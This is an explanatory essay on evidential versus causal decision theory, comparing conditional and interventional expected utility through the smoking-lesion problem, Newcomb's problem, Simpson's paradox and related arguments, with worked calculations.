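# Conditional or interventional expected utility, and what the choice assumes about free will

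## Two ways to calculate the expected value of an act

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure of the outcome. The standard rule is to pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good the act's possible outcomes would be, weighted by how likely they are. There are two ways to compute that average. The conditional expectation, written E[U | a], is the average utility the agent expects on learning that she does act a. The interventional expectation, written E[U | do(a)], is the average utility she expects if something directly makes her do a and disconnects the act from its usual causes.

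In most everyday choices the two averages are the same. They can differ when an act and an outcome share a cause, because the act is then a sign of the outcome even if it does nothing to produce it. The philosopher Robert Nozick published a famous case of this kind in 1969, and decision theorists have disagreed ever since about which average a rational agent should maximise. Part of the disagreement concerns free will, specifically whether the agent may regard her choice as independent of the causes that shaped her.

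### Utility, credence and expected utility

An act is an option open to the agent, and an outcome is a way things may turn out after she acts. Utility is a number representing how much she values an outcome. Credence is her degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability, so a credence of 0.9 in rain means she is 90% confident that it will rain.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, she is 90% confident of passing, and if she does not, 20% confident. If she studies, she has no fun, and passing has utility 1 for her and failing −8. If she has fun instead, passing has utility 5 and failing −2. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

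A student who reasons that she will either pass or fail, that idleness is more fun in both cases, and that she should therefore not study is wrongly holding the probability of passing fixed when it depends on what she does. "Depends on" can mean either that her act is evidence about the outcome or that it influences the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the second, because the first toss is evidence about the bias, but it does not influence the second toss. Studying is evidence that the student will pass and also helps her to pass, so we don't need to choose between the two meanings in her case.

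The conditional expectation uses the evidential meaning. The probability of a state s conditional on an act a is

P(s | a) = P(s and a) / P(a),

and the conditional expectation averages utility with those probabilities:

E[U | a] = Σ P(s | a) U(a, s), summing over the states s.

The definition requires P(a) to be above zero, so the agent must have some credence that she will perform each act she is considering. Some philosophers think a deliberating agent cannot have such credences.

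### Causal graphs and the do-operator

Calculating the interventional expectation requires a causal graph as well as credences. A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from causes to their direct effects, with no loops. *Causal Models* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a gas grill. The knob controls the gas level, the gas level and the igniter control the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. The knob is exogenous, meaning no other variable in the model causes it.

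Now suppose the knob is on high, but someone overrides the mechanism and holds the flame at low. The meat comes out rare and the knob stays on high, because changing the flame affects only what the flame causes. This is an intervention, which replaces the usual causes of one variable and leaves every other mechanism alone. On the diagram, the arrows into the flame are deleted. Someone who merely saw a low flame, however, would have reason to suspect that the knob was on low.

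The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(x) for interventions. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, stresses that the assumptions in a causal graph lie in its missing arrows. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that one variable has no direct effect on another, while including it only allows for the possibility of an effect.

A common cause is a factor that influences both the act and the outcome, so the two are correlated even if neither affects the other. For instance, falling air pressure lowers the barometer reading and brings the storm. A low reading is therefore a sign of a storm, but only to someone who does not already know the pressure. The usual term for this is that the pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, uses barometers to mock the idea of choosing by conditional probabilities.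 People who chose this way would tamper with barometers to keep storms away, and patients would avoid the doctor to make serious illness less likely.

The formula for an intervention takes a few lines to derive. Let g be the state of a common cause, a the act and y the outcome. The graph has arrows from the common cause to the act and to the outcome, and perhaps one from the act to the outcome. The probability of any combination is then a product with one factor for each variable:

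P(g, a, y) = P(g) P(a | g) P(y | a, g).

The middle factor describes how the common cause influences the act. An intervention removes that influence, so the factor drops out, leaving P(g) P(y | a, g). Summing over the possible states of the common cause gives the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | a, g) P(g), summing over g.

Ordinary conditioning on the act gives

P(y | a) = Σ P(y | a, g) P(g | a), summing over g.

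The formulas differ in a single term, as Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, bring out by setting them side by side. Conditioning weights each state of the common cause by P(g | a), the credence in it after taking the act as evidence. Intervening weights each state by P(g), the credence the agent had already. The interventional expectation then averages utility in the usual way:

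E[U | do(a)] = Σ P(y | do(a)) U(a, y), summing over y.

In the adjustment formula, g can stand for all the direct causes of the act taken together, but measuring all of them is often unnecessary. A smaller set of factors is enough if it satisfies Pearl's back-door criterion, which requires that no factor in the set be an effect of the act and that the factors together block every path between act and outcome that begins with an arrow into the act.

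The two probabilities can differ greatly. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof about a minimal case in which the act and the outcome both copy a common cause. If the common cause is present with probability p, the outcome has probability 1 conditional on the act and probability p under an intervention that sets the act. When p is 0.01, someone who observes the act can be certain of the outcome, but bringing about the act by intervention leaves the outcome's probability at 1%.

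### The smoking lesion

In the smoking-lesion problem, a genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Tobacco companies promoted a theory like this in the 1950s to explain why smokers had more cancer. Smoking does in fact cause lung cancer, and Everitt and colleagues prefer a version with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats, but most of the literature has kept the older story. Take these figures:

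| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability of smoking | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of cancer | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Smoking is worth +10 to the agent and cancer −100. She does not know whether she has the lesion.

The conditional expectation uses the probability of cancer given each act. The share of people who smoke is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Smokers with the lesion are 0.16 of the population, so P(lesion | smoke) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. Abstainers are 0.68 of the population and abstainers with the lesion are 0.04, so P(lesion | abstain) is 0.04 / 0.68, or about 0.059. The probability of cancer is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275 given smoking, and 0.059 × 0.5 + 0.941 × 0.05, or about 0.076, given abstaining. The conditional expected value is 10 − 27.5 = −17.5 for smoking and about −7.6 for abstaining.

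To calculate the interventional expectation, we delete the arrow from the lesion to smoking. The credence in the lesion then stays at 0.2 whichever act the agent considers, so the probability of cancer is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. Smoking is worth 10 − 14 = −4, and abstaining is worth −14.

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of cancer, conditional | 0.275 | 0.076 |
| Conditional expectation | −17.5 | −7.6 |
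| Probability of cancer, interventional | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Interventional expectation | −4 | −14 |

An agent who maximises conditional expectation abstains, while one who maximises interventional expectation smokes. For people with the lesion, smoking is worth −40 and abstaining −50. For people without it, smoking is worth 5 and abstaining −5. Smoking is therefore better by 10 in each group. Its conditional value is lower overall only because smokers are much more likely to have the lesion.

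Both sets of figures are correct. An insurer who wants to estimate how many of her smoking customers will get cancer needs the conditional probability, 0.275. A health official who wants to know what a smoking ban would achieve needs the interventional figures, which show that it would prevent no cancers. The dispute is about whether an agent making her own decision is more like the insurer or the official.

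The interventional figures also depend on a causal assumption that cannot be derived from the statistics on smoking and cancer. Suppose another agent knows the same cancer rates, 27.5% among smokers and 7.6% among abstainers, but believes that smoking causes the whole difference and that there is no lesion. Her conditional values are still −17.5 for smoking and −7.6 for abstaining, but her interventional values are now the same, so she should abstain on either calculation. Pearl's general principle is that every causal conclusion rests on a causal assumption that observation without experiment cannot test.

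The correlation between the lesion and smoking also depends on how people choose. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, notes that if everyone chose by calculating one of these expectations, and the lesion affected neither their calculations nor their beliefs, it would have no effect on who smokes. The 0.8 and 0.2 in the table must describe a population in which at least some people choose in another way, so it is debatable whether those rates apply to an agent who does calculate.

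### Newcomb's problem

Nozick's 1969 example came from the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that she would take that box alone. She knows all this, but not what the forecast was. Her possible winnings are:

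| | If she one-boxes | If she two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Million in the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Opaque box empty | $0 | $1,000 |

Let utility be proportional to money, and let the predictor be right 99% of the time about people who take one box and about people who take two. The conditional expectations are

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

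The usual causal graph for the problem contains a common cause, namely whatever facts about the agent the predictor relied on. Those facts lead to the prediction, which fixes the contents of the box, and they also lead to the choice. There is no arrow from the choice to the prediction, because the prediction came first. An intervention on the choice therefore leaves the agent's credence that the million is there untouched. Call that credence q. The interventional expectations are

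one box: q × $1,000,000

two boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever q is. The description of the problem does not specify q, which depends on how likely the agent thought she was to take one box before she decided. If she thought this was 70% likely, q is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, so taking one box is worth $696,000 and taking both is worth $697,000.

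Conditional expected utility ranks one-boxing higher even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the predictor's accuracy is r, one-boxing has a conditional value of $1,000,000 × r, and two-boxing has a conditional value of $1,001,000 × (1 − r) + $1,000 × r = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × r. One-boxing has the higher value when r is above 0.5005. The threshold is this low because the million is a thousand times the smaller prize. If the opaque box's possible prize were $10,000 instead, the predictor would have to be right more than 55% of the time.

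That matters because forecasts slightly better than chance are common. Everitt and colleagues give the examples of employers judging whether a worker is trustworthy and parents guessing what their children intend. They add that an AI system could be much easier to predict, since a predictor might have its source code.

A similar structure appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the two players think alike. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, each player gets five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets eight years. Suppose the agent is 80% confident that her partner will do whatever she does, and counts each year as −1. Confessing then has a conditional value of −4, and silence has one of −2.4. But the partner is in another room, and the agent's choice cannot affect what she does. If q is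 now the agent's credence that her partner confesses, the interventional value of confessing exceeds that of silence by 1 + 2q, which is always positive.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory is the view that a rational agent maximises conditional expectation. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave its classic statement in 1965. Causal decision theory is the view that a rational agent weighs only what her act would bring about. It grew out of attempts to deal with Newcomb's problem and has several formulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces their early history.

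Robert Stalnaker made the first proposal in a letter to David Lewis in 1972. He suggested replacing the probability of a state s conditional on an act a with the probability of the subjunctive conditional "if the agent were to do a, then s would obtain". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea and published it in 1978. They distinguished an act's "value", its worth as news, from its "utility", how effectively it gets the agent what she wants, and argued that she should maximise utility.

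Some conditionals of this kind may be neither true nor false. If nobody tosses a coin, for example, there may be no fact about how it would have landed. In 1980 Brian Skyrms offered a version of the calculation that doesn't use such conditionals. He separates the factors the agent's act may influence from those outside her influence. He then calculates the act's expected utility under each full specification of the outside factors and averages the results, weighting each by her unconditional credence in that specification.

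Lewis's 1981 version averages an act's value over dependency hypotheses, which are full hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend on her acts. In a simple version of the smoking case, the two hypotheses are that she will get cancer whatever she does (credence 0.14) and that she will escape it whatever she does (credence 0.86). Smoking is worth 0.14 × (−90) + 0.86 × 10 = −4, and abstaining is worth 0.14 × (−100) = −14. The adjustment formula gave the same figures.

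Maximising E[U | do(a)] is therefore one version of causal decision theory among several. These versions recommend the same acts wherever their background assumptions hold, and philosophers have looked for special cases where those assumptions fail. Graphical methods settle how to calculate the effect of an intervention from a given graph, but they do not show that an agent making up her mind should think of herself as intervening. Pearl's view that the graphical version has settled what should replace conditional probability in the formula for expected utility therefore seems too strong. Philosophers remain divided, and Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses in which 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

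### When the two quantities agree

The two weightings, P(g | a) and P(g), are the same if the factor g has no influence on the act. If g influences the outcome only through the act, the choice of weighting makes no difference. So when nothing causes both the act and the outcome, and the outcome does not cause the act, E[U | a] and E[U | do(a)] must be equal. Pearl proves this for the case where the background factors that affect the outcome are independent of whatever produced the act. Randomised trials create that situation by using a coin toss, which has no other connection with anyone's health, to decide who takes the drug.

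*Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) makes the converse claim that the two quantities differ whenever a common cause is unobserved or uncontrolled. This is usually true, but the influences of two common causes can cancel out. A common cause also doesn't make the quantities differ once the agent knows its state. For example, if a test shows that she has the lesion, smoking is worth −40 and abstaining −50 on both calculations.

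All this assumes that the agent has not learned certain other things, above all an effect of her act. Learning about a common effect of two independent causes can make each cause evidence about the other. For example, if you toss two fair coins, the result of one is normally no evidence about the result of the other. But if a truthful witness reports that at least one landed tails, and you then see that the first landed heads, you can conclude that the second landed tails.

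Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) describe a medical puzzle in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*. Infants born to smokers die more often than other infants, but among infants with low birth weight, those born to smokers die less often. This may be because smoking lowers birth weight, but so do more serious problems such as birth defects. An underweight infant whose mother did not smoke is therefore more likely to have one of these other problems. Among underweight infants, a mother's smoking is evidence against the other problems, although it does not prevent them.

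Cinelli and colleagues show that learning a fact can be misleading even when the fact is not an effect of the act, though decision theorists sometimes write as if only effects of the act posed this problem. Suppose one person's altruism leads her to take part in civic life, a second person's altruism does the same for him, and both traits made it more likely that the two would become friends. Learning that they are friends can turn her civic activity into evidence about his, even if neither has ever influenced the other. This happens because their friendship is a common effect of her altruism, which causes her act, and his altruism, which causes the outcome.

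Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, states the causal Markov condition in plain language. Two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a common cause, or they both cause something whose value is already known. The conditional and interventional expectations must therefore agree if the act's influence on the outcome is the only open connection between act and outcome. This requires that no unknown common cause links the two and that nothing the agent has learned has opened another path between them. The agent's credences must also respect the causal graph, and whether rational credences always do is disputed.

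If the act is exogenous, meaning that nothing in the model causes it, it cannot share a cause with the outcome. The friendship case cannot arise either, since it needs a cause of the act. Only learning about an effect of the act can then make the two quantities differ. It therefore matters a great deal whether an agent may regard her own choice as exogenous, and this question connects decision theory to the older debate about free will.

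Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything that happens, including our choices. Compatibilism is the view that an agent can be free even if determinism is true. Libertarianism about free will is the view that we have free will and that free will requires choices that prior causes don't determine.

Neither calculation assumes any of these views. In the example, one in five carriers of the lesion abstains, so the lesion does not determine anyone's choice, but it still reverses the ranking. The two calculations can also give the same result when a choice is fully determined, if the causes of the choice affect the outcome only through the choice.

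## The case for each quantity

The philosopher David Papineau argued briefly for conditional expectation in a 2001 passage that Stern quotes. Evidential decision theory recommends the acts that make desired results most probable, and Papineau thought this hardly needed defending, since everybody wants it to be probable that they will get what they want.

The argument's premises are that an agent wants the results she desires to be as probable as possible, and that the relevant probability is the one she would assign on learning what she does. Together they imply that she should maximise conditional expected utility.

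A causal decision theorist can accept that she wants good results to be probable but deny that the relevant probability is the one conditional on her act. An act can "make" a result probable by helping to produce it or merely by being a sign of it. In the smoking-lesion problem, abstaining is a sign that the agent will escape cancer, but it does not prevent the disease. Someone who wants to avoid cancer has reason to hope she lacks the lesion, but it is less clear that she has reason to give up smoking just to get evidence that she lacks it.

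### Why one-boxers end up richer

Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, say that the best-known argument for evidential decision theory appeals to money. Two hypothetical people face Newcomb's problem every month for years, forgetting each round before the next. One always takes only the opaque box, and the other always takes both. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the one-boxer averages $900,000 a month and the two-boxer $101,000. Everyone, including the two-boxer, can see this in advance. Ahmed and Price conclude that causal decision theory recommends an option that foreseeably does worse, and that choosing the other is rational.

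That conclusion needs a premise connecting average returns with rationality. The obvious candidate is that an option is rational if and only if it maximises average return. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, objects that this begs the question, because the average return on an option in this sense just is its conditional expectation. Wells restates the argument as an inference to the best explanation:

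1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow evidential decision theory are richer, on average, than people who follow causal decision theory.
2. The best explanation of this difference is that the first group is following rational advice and the second group is not.
3. So evidential decision theory gives the rational advice.

Causal decision theorists offer another explanation, that the two-boxers had less money in front of them. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replied on the two-boxers' behalf that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, since their boxes held no millions when they chose.

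Wells supports this reply with a variant in which an observer looks at each player the day before and puts the million in the opaque box if the player has blue eyes. Blue-eyed players happen to take one box, and everyone else takes both. The one-boxers will be much richer, but their eye colour explains their wealth, and every month they leave $1,000 behind for no reason. If Newcomb's predictor scans the players' brains for a neural property that one-boxers usually have, that property explains their wealth in the same way.

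Evidentialists (supporters of evidential decision theory) can answer that the blue-eyes game is different because the players know their own eye colour. Taking one box then gives them no new evidence about the million, so evidential decision theory recommends taking both, as Wells acknowledges. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, gives the general form of this answer. Comparing two people's winnings is fair only if they faced the same choice, with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Someone who can see a million in a transparent box faces a different choice from someone who can see that the box is empty. But the two players in the original problem have the same evidence, so the one-boxer thinks the comparison is fair.

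The two-boxer in the dialogue wants to compare players who find the million equally often. A two-boxer can expect to find the million 10% of the time, so taking both boxes earns $101,000 on average. Taking one box with the same odds would have earned $100,000. A one-boxer can expect to find it 90% of the time, so taking one box earns $900,000 on average, and taking both with the same odds would have earned $901,000. Two-boxing is $1,000 better in both cases.

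However, this comparison can't be a general test of rationality. In another game in the dialogue, there is $100 behind either a black door or a white door. A predictor that is right 80% of the time has put it behind the door it predicted the player wouldn't open. A player who always opens the black door earns $20 on average, but the white door would have earned her $80 in the same rounds. The reverse is true for a player who always opens the white door. So both choices would be irrational by this test, although the doors are interchangeable.

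Lewis thought the argument about riches ended in a standoff. Two-boxers believe that a good enough predictor can arrange for irrational people to be rich. Evidentialists can't agree, at least when the players know the rules. Suppose the predictor announces that the million will now go to whoever makes the choice with the lower conditional expectation. If that choice were one-boxing, one-boxing would be a sign of the million, which would give it the higher conditional expectation. The same would be true of two-boxing. The predictor therefore can't carry out the policy, and by the evidentialist's standard, large and foreseeable rewards always go to the rational choice. Each side's view of the money is consistent with its own view of rationality.

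Wells tries to settle the dispute with a game in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The player must take the box, either for free or for $3,000, and paying gets her nothing extra. After the toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay. If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects her not to pay, it turns a light on. If the box holds the bill and the predictor expects her to pay, it turns the light off. In the other two cases, it tosses a second coin to decide. Before deciding whether to pay for the box, the player can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

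Assume that the predictor is never wrong. The conditional expectations after looking are then:

| | Pay for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

For example, if the light is on and she pays, the box must hold the cheque, because the light would be off if the bill were inside. She gains $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If the light is on and she takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it holds the bill.

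An evidentialist who looked would therefore pay for the box whatever she saw, and would lose $2,000 a round on average. She foresees this, so she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, then takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. This time the contents of the box can't explain the difference, because the same fair coin determined them for both players.

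Ahmed replied that the two players don't start in equivalent situations, because each knows which theory she will follow later. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, answers that this is also true in Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer an empty one. If this difference makes it unfair to compare the players' wealth, the comparison in the original argument is unfair too.

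Weatherson also has an example that avoids Ahmed's objection. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "up" or "down". A demon who has predicted her strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. Every theory recommends "up" if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, an evidentialist says "down". The demon then guesses correctly and she gets 44 points. She gets 40 points for heads, so her average is 42. One version of causal decision theory recommends "up" in both cases. The demon then guesses at random, and the player averages 127, largely because she gets 400 points when the coin lands heads and the demon guesses tails.

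Weatherson doesn't conclude that causal decision theory is correct. If the prize were less than 60 points instead of 400, the evidentialist would do better on average. Yet the size of that prize doesn't affect what the player should do after tails, the only situation where the two theories disagree. Average winnings are evidence about which theory it would have been best to adopt before the game, and that seems to be a different question from which act is rational during the game.

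### The dominance argument

The main argument for interventional expectation is that two-boxing is better whatever the opaque box contains. Its steps are:

1. Nothing the agent does now affects whether the million is in the box.
2. If the million is there, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.
3. If the million is not there, she also gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.
4. If one act is better than another in every state, and her choice doesn't affect which state obtains, she should choose the better act.
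5. So she should take both boxes.

The description of the problem guarantees everything here except the general principle in step 4. The statistician L. J. Savage introduced a version of it in 1954 as the "sure-thing principle". In his example, a businessman is deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he should buy without knowing who will win.

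Savage's wording left out the condition that the choice must not affect the state. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, recounts Jeffrey's counterexample. Suppose the election is for mayor and buying the property would help the Democrat win. If the businessman thinks a Democratic mayor would be a disaster for the city, he could reasonably refuse to buy before the election, even though buying would be a good deal once either candidate had won.

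Jeffrey's remedy was to restrict the principle to cases where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. Pearl thinks this excludes too much. For acts f and g and a state B, he requires only that

P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g)).

The interventional expectations of the two acts then average over the states with the same weights, so an act that is better in every state must also be better on average.

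Newcomb's problem meets Pearl's condition but not Jeffrey's, because the choice is correlated with the prediction but doesn't influence it. Deciding between the two conditions therefore amounts to deciding between the two theories. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision* uses one formula for expected utility and defines evidential decision theory by requiring the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, and causal decision theory by requiring them to be causally independent. An evidentialist can accept Pearl's proof, which is about interventional expectations, and deny that she should maximise them. Taken as a proof, the dominance argument begs the question, as does the premise about average returns.

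Even so, ignoring dominance can lead an evidentialist to pay to avoid free information. Wells describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player can look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. Once she has looked, even an evidentialist takes both boxes, whether the opaque one is full or empty. She knows this in advance, and since two-boxers usually find the opaque box empty, she expects $101,000 if she looks and $900,000, before the fee, if she doesn't. She would therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look. Wells concedes that with a small fee evidentialists still end up richer than causal decision theorists who look, but defending the choice on that basis repeats the argument from riches.

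### Patients, doctors and Simpson's paradox

Pearl argues against conditional expectation by describing what would happen if people acted on it. In one of his examples, patients would avoid going to the doctor. Suppose that 10% of people are seriously ill, and that 80% of them see a doctor in a given month, compared with 10% of everyone else. About 47% of the people who see a doctor are then seriously ill, compared with about 2% of the people who don't. Someone who used these figures as her conditional probabilities would conclude that seeing a doctor was a very bad idea unless the treatment was extremely good.

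A subtler example comes from a set of slides. Pearl, in *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, considers a drug with the following results:

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (0.6) | 7 of 10 (0.7) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (0.2) | 9 of 30 (0.3) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (0.5) | 16 of 40 (0.4) |

Both men and women recovered less often if they took the drug, but overall, people who took it recovered more often than people who didn't. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It happens because men recovered more often than women with or without the drug, and men made up three quarters of the people who took it but one quarter of those who didn't.

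Let recovery have utility 1 and failure to recover utility 0. Conditioning on the pooled data gives

P(recovery | drug) = 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5

P(recovery | no drug) = 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4,

which favours the drug. The adjustment formula uses the share of men in the whole group, which is one half, for both acts:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5.

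This favours withholding the drug. A doctor who relied on conditional frequencies would refuse the drug to every patient whose sex she knew, man or woman, but prescribe it to patients who hadn't disclosed their sex.

The adjusted figures are correct only because the drug doesn't change anyone's sex. Pearl keeps the same numbers but replaces the men with patients who have normal blood pressure after treatment, and the women with patients who have high blood pressure. Suppose the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, so that three quarters of treated patients end up with normal blood pressure and only one quarter of untreated patients do. Adjusting for blood pressure would ignore this benefit, so the pooled figures of 0.5 and 0.4 are now the right ones, and the doctor should prescribe the drug. Since identical statistics can support opposite decisions, Pearl concludes that no purely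 statistical rule can select the right table.

The pooled figures can also be right when the groups really are men and women. The mathematician Colin Blyth devised a guessing game, which Pearl describes in the article on the sure-thing principle. In a version based on this table, the player draws patients' records at random until she finds a patient who took the drug or, if she prefers, one who didn't. She then bets a dollar that the patient recovered. She should look for a patient who took the drug, because she will win half the time instead of 40% of the time. This doesn't violate the dominance principle, because her choice affects whether the patient she bets on is a man.

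### The evidentialist's answer

An evidentialist can reply that Pearl has put the wrong numbers into the conditional expectation. P(s | a) is the agent's own credence in s, given that she does a and everything else she knows. The frequency of s among people in a data set who did a is evidence for what that credence should be, but it may not be good evidence if she knows of ways she differs from them.

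The woman who is thinking of seeing a doctor already knows how she feels. People with her symptoms are about as likely to be ill whether or not they make an appointment, so staying at home isn't evidence that she is well. The doctor with the drug doesn't know whether her patient is a man or a woman, so the patient's sex can't influence what she prescribes. If half of her patients are men, her credence that this one is a man should be 0.5 whatever she decides. Her conditional expectation is then 0.4 for prescribing the drug and 0.5 for withholding it, as in Pearl's calculation. In the original study, something led men to take the drug more often, but nothing similar affects her decision.

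To reach these credences she has to use causal beliefs, such as the belief that the drug can change a patient's blood pressure but not their sex. This doesn't turn evidential decision theory into causal decision theory, because an agent can treat causal beliefs as evidence like any other and still maximise conditional expectation. In Newcomb's problem she also believes that a reliable predictor has studied her, so one-boxing is still evidence that she will get the million, and she takes one box.

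This answer deals with Pearl's examples, but it can't remove every conflict between an act's effects and what it is a sign of, because some common causes leave no trace in what the agent knows about herself. Papineau came to defend causal decision theory partly because of cases like this, as Arlo Costa, in a review of Papineau's *The Roots of Reason*, explains. In one of them, a chemical in the blood causes lung cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. The chemical is psychologically undetectable and doesn't influence what anyone decides. It only affects whether people carry out their decisions:

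| Probability of smoking | With the chemical | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decides to smoke | 99.9% | 95% |
| Decides not to smoke | 40% | 1% |

Suppose 20% of people have the chemical and half of all people decide to smoke. Then about 27% of smokers have the chemical, compared with 13% of non-smokers, so smoking is bad news even for someone who has perfect knowledge of her own mind. Papineau thinks she should smoke anyway, and that evidentialists have no good way to reach that conclusion.

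Arlo Costa replies that evidentialists can evaluate the decision to smoke rather than the act of smoking. The chemical is equally common, at 20%, among people who decide to smoke and people who decide not to, so the decision isn't bad news and an evidentialist can make it. This seems right, but it works only because Papineau made the decision independent of the chemical. If the chemical also influenced decisions in a way the agent couldn't detect, deciding to smoke would be bad news too.

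### When the best act is to leave things alone

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that evidential decision theory has trouble even in ordinary cases that involve no common cause. Suppose your computer works most of the time but occasionally freezes. You don't know how to repair it and there is no repair shop nearby. You should leave it alone, because that won't affect how likely it is to work, and tinkering with it will make it less likely to work. You can reach this conclusion without knowing any of the probabilities.

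Vassend thinks an evidentialist would have to express these reasons as

P(works | leave alone) = P(works)

P(works | tinker) < P(works).

The difficulty is that P(works) is an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely you are to do each act, so if one equals the average, the other can't be below it. Suppose the probability of the computer working is 0.9 if you leave it alone and 0.5 if you tinker, and you are 60% confident that you will leave it alone. Then P(works) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Leaving the computer alone raises the probability from 0.74 to 0.9, although it was supposed to make no difference. Going to the cinema instead of tinkering would raise it too.

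Vassend intends the result to apply even to agents who have no credences about their own acts. He requires only that some assignment of probabilities to the acts be consistent with the agent's other credences. But both of the statements above are consistent with an assignment that gives probability 1 to leaving the computer alone. They contradict each other only if tinkering has positive probability.

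Causal decision theory can accommodate both reasons. Vassend's simplest example is a mechanism that works when its switch matches a hidden state, which the switch normally follows. Suppose the two hidden states are equally likely and the switch, left alone, matches the state 90% of the time. If you force the switch into either position, you delete the arrow from the hidden state to the switch, and the mechanism works only half the time. If you leave it alone, you delete no arrows, and the mechanism still works 90% of the time.

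There are no common causes for the evidentialist to condition on here, but her distinction between frequencies and credences still helps. Vassend imagines that the computer has malfunctioned about once every three weeks, and says it would be natural to be two-thirds confident that it won't malfunction next week. But this record comes from weeks when nobody tinkered with the computer, so it supports a credence of two thirds that the computer will work if you leave it alone. If you think you might take it apart tomorrow, you should be less confident than that overall, whichever decision theory you accept.

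An evidentialist can also choose correctly without relying on both of Vassend's reasons. She only needs to believe that the computer is more likely to work if she leaves it alone than if she tinkers. She can believe this without exact numbers, because of the computer's record and her lack of skill.

Vassend anticipates much of this. He allows that an evidentialist could keep two sets of credences, one about the computer apart from her choices and one that takes her choices into account, but he thinks only causal reasoning would justify having both. He also warns that if evidentialists may arrive at their credences however they like, they could set P(cancer | smoking) equal to P(cancer | do(smoking)), and the two theories would no longer differ.

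That doesn't follow, because evidentialists have to respect the evidence and can't choose their credences freely. Someone who knows that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, and has no reason to think she is an exception, can't decide to regard the million as equally likely whichever act she chooses. Vassend's argument therefore seems to count mainly against evidentialists who hope to do without causation altogether, since they would struggle to say that going to the cinema makes no difference to the computer. An evidentialist who has causal beliefs, and denies only that she should maximise interventional expectation, can say this and leave the computer alone.

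### Which disputes are about the rule

We can test whether a dispute is about the rule or about the credences by giving both sides the same credences and causal beliefs and seeing whether they still disagree. In the doctor and drug examples, they don't. Once the agent's credences reflect her own situation, both rules recommend seeing the doctor when she has worrying symptoms and withholding the drug from the patient of undisclosed sex. Both also recommend leaving the computer alone in the computer example, and the remaining question there is how an agent may justify her credences.

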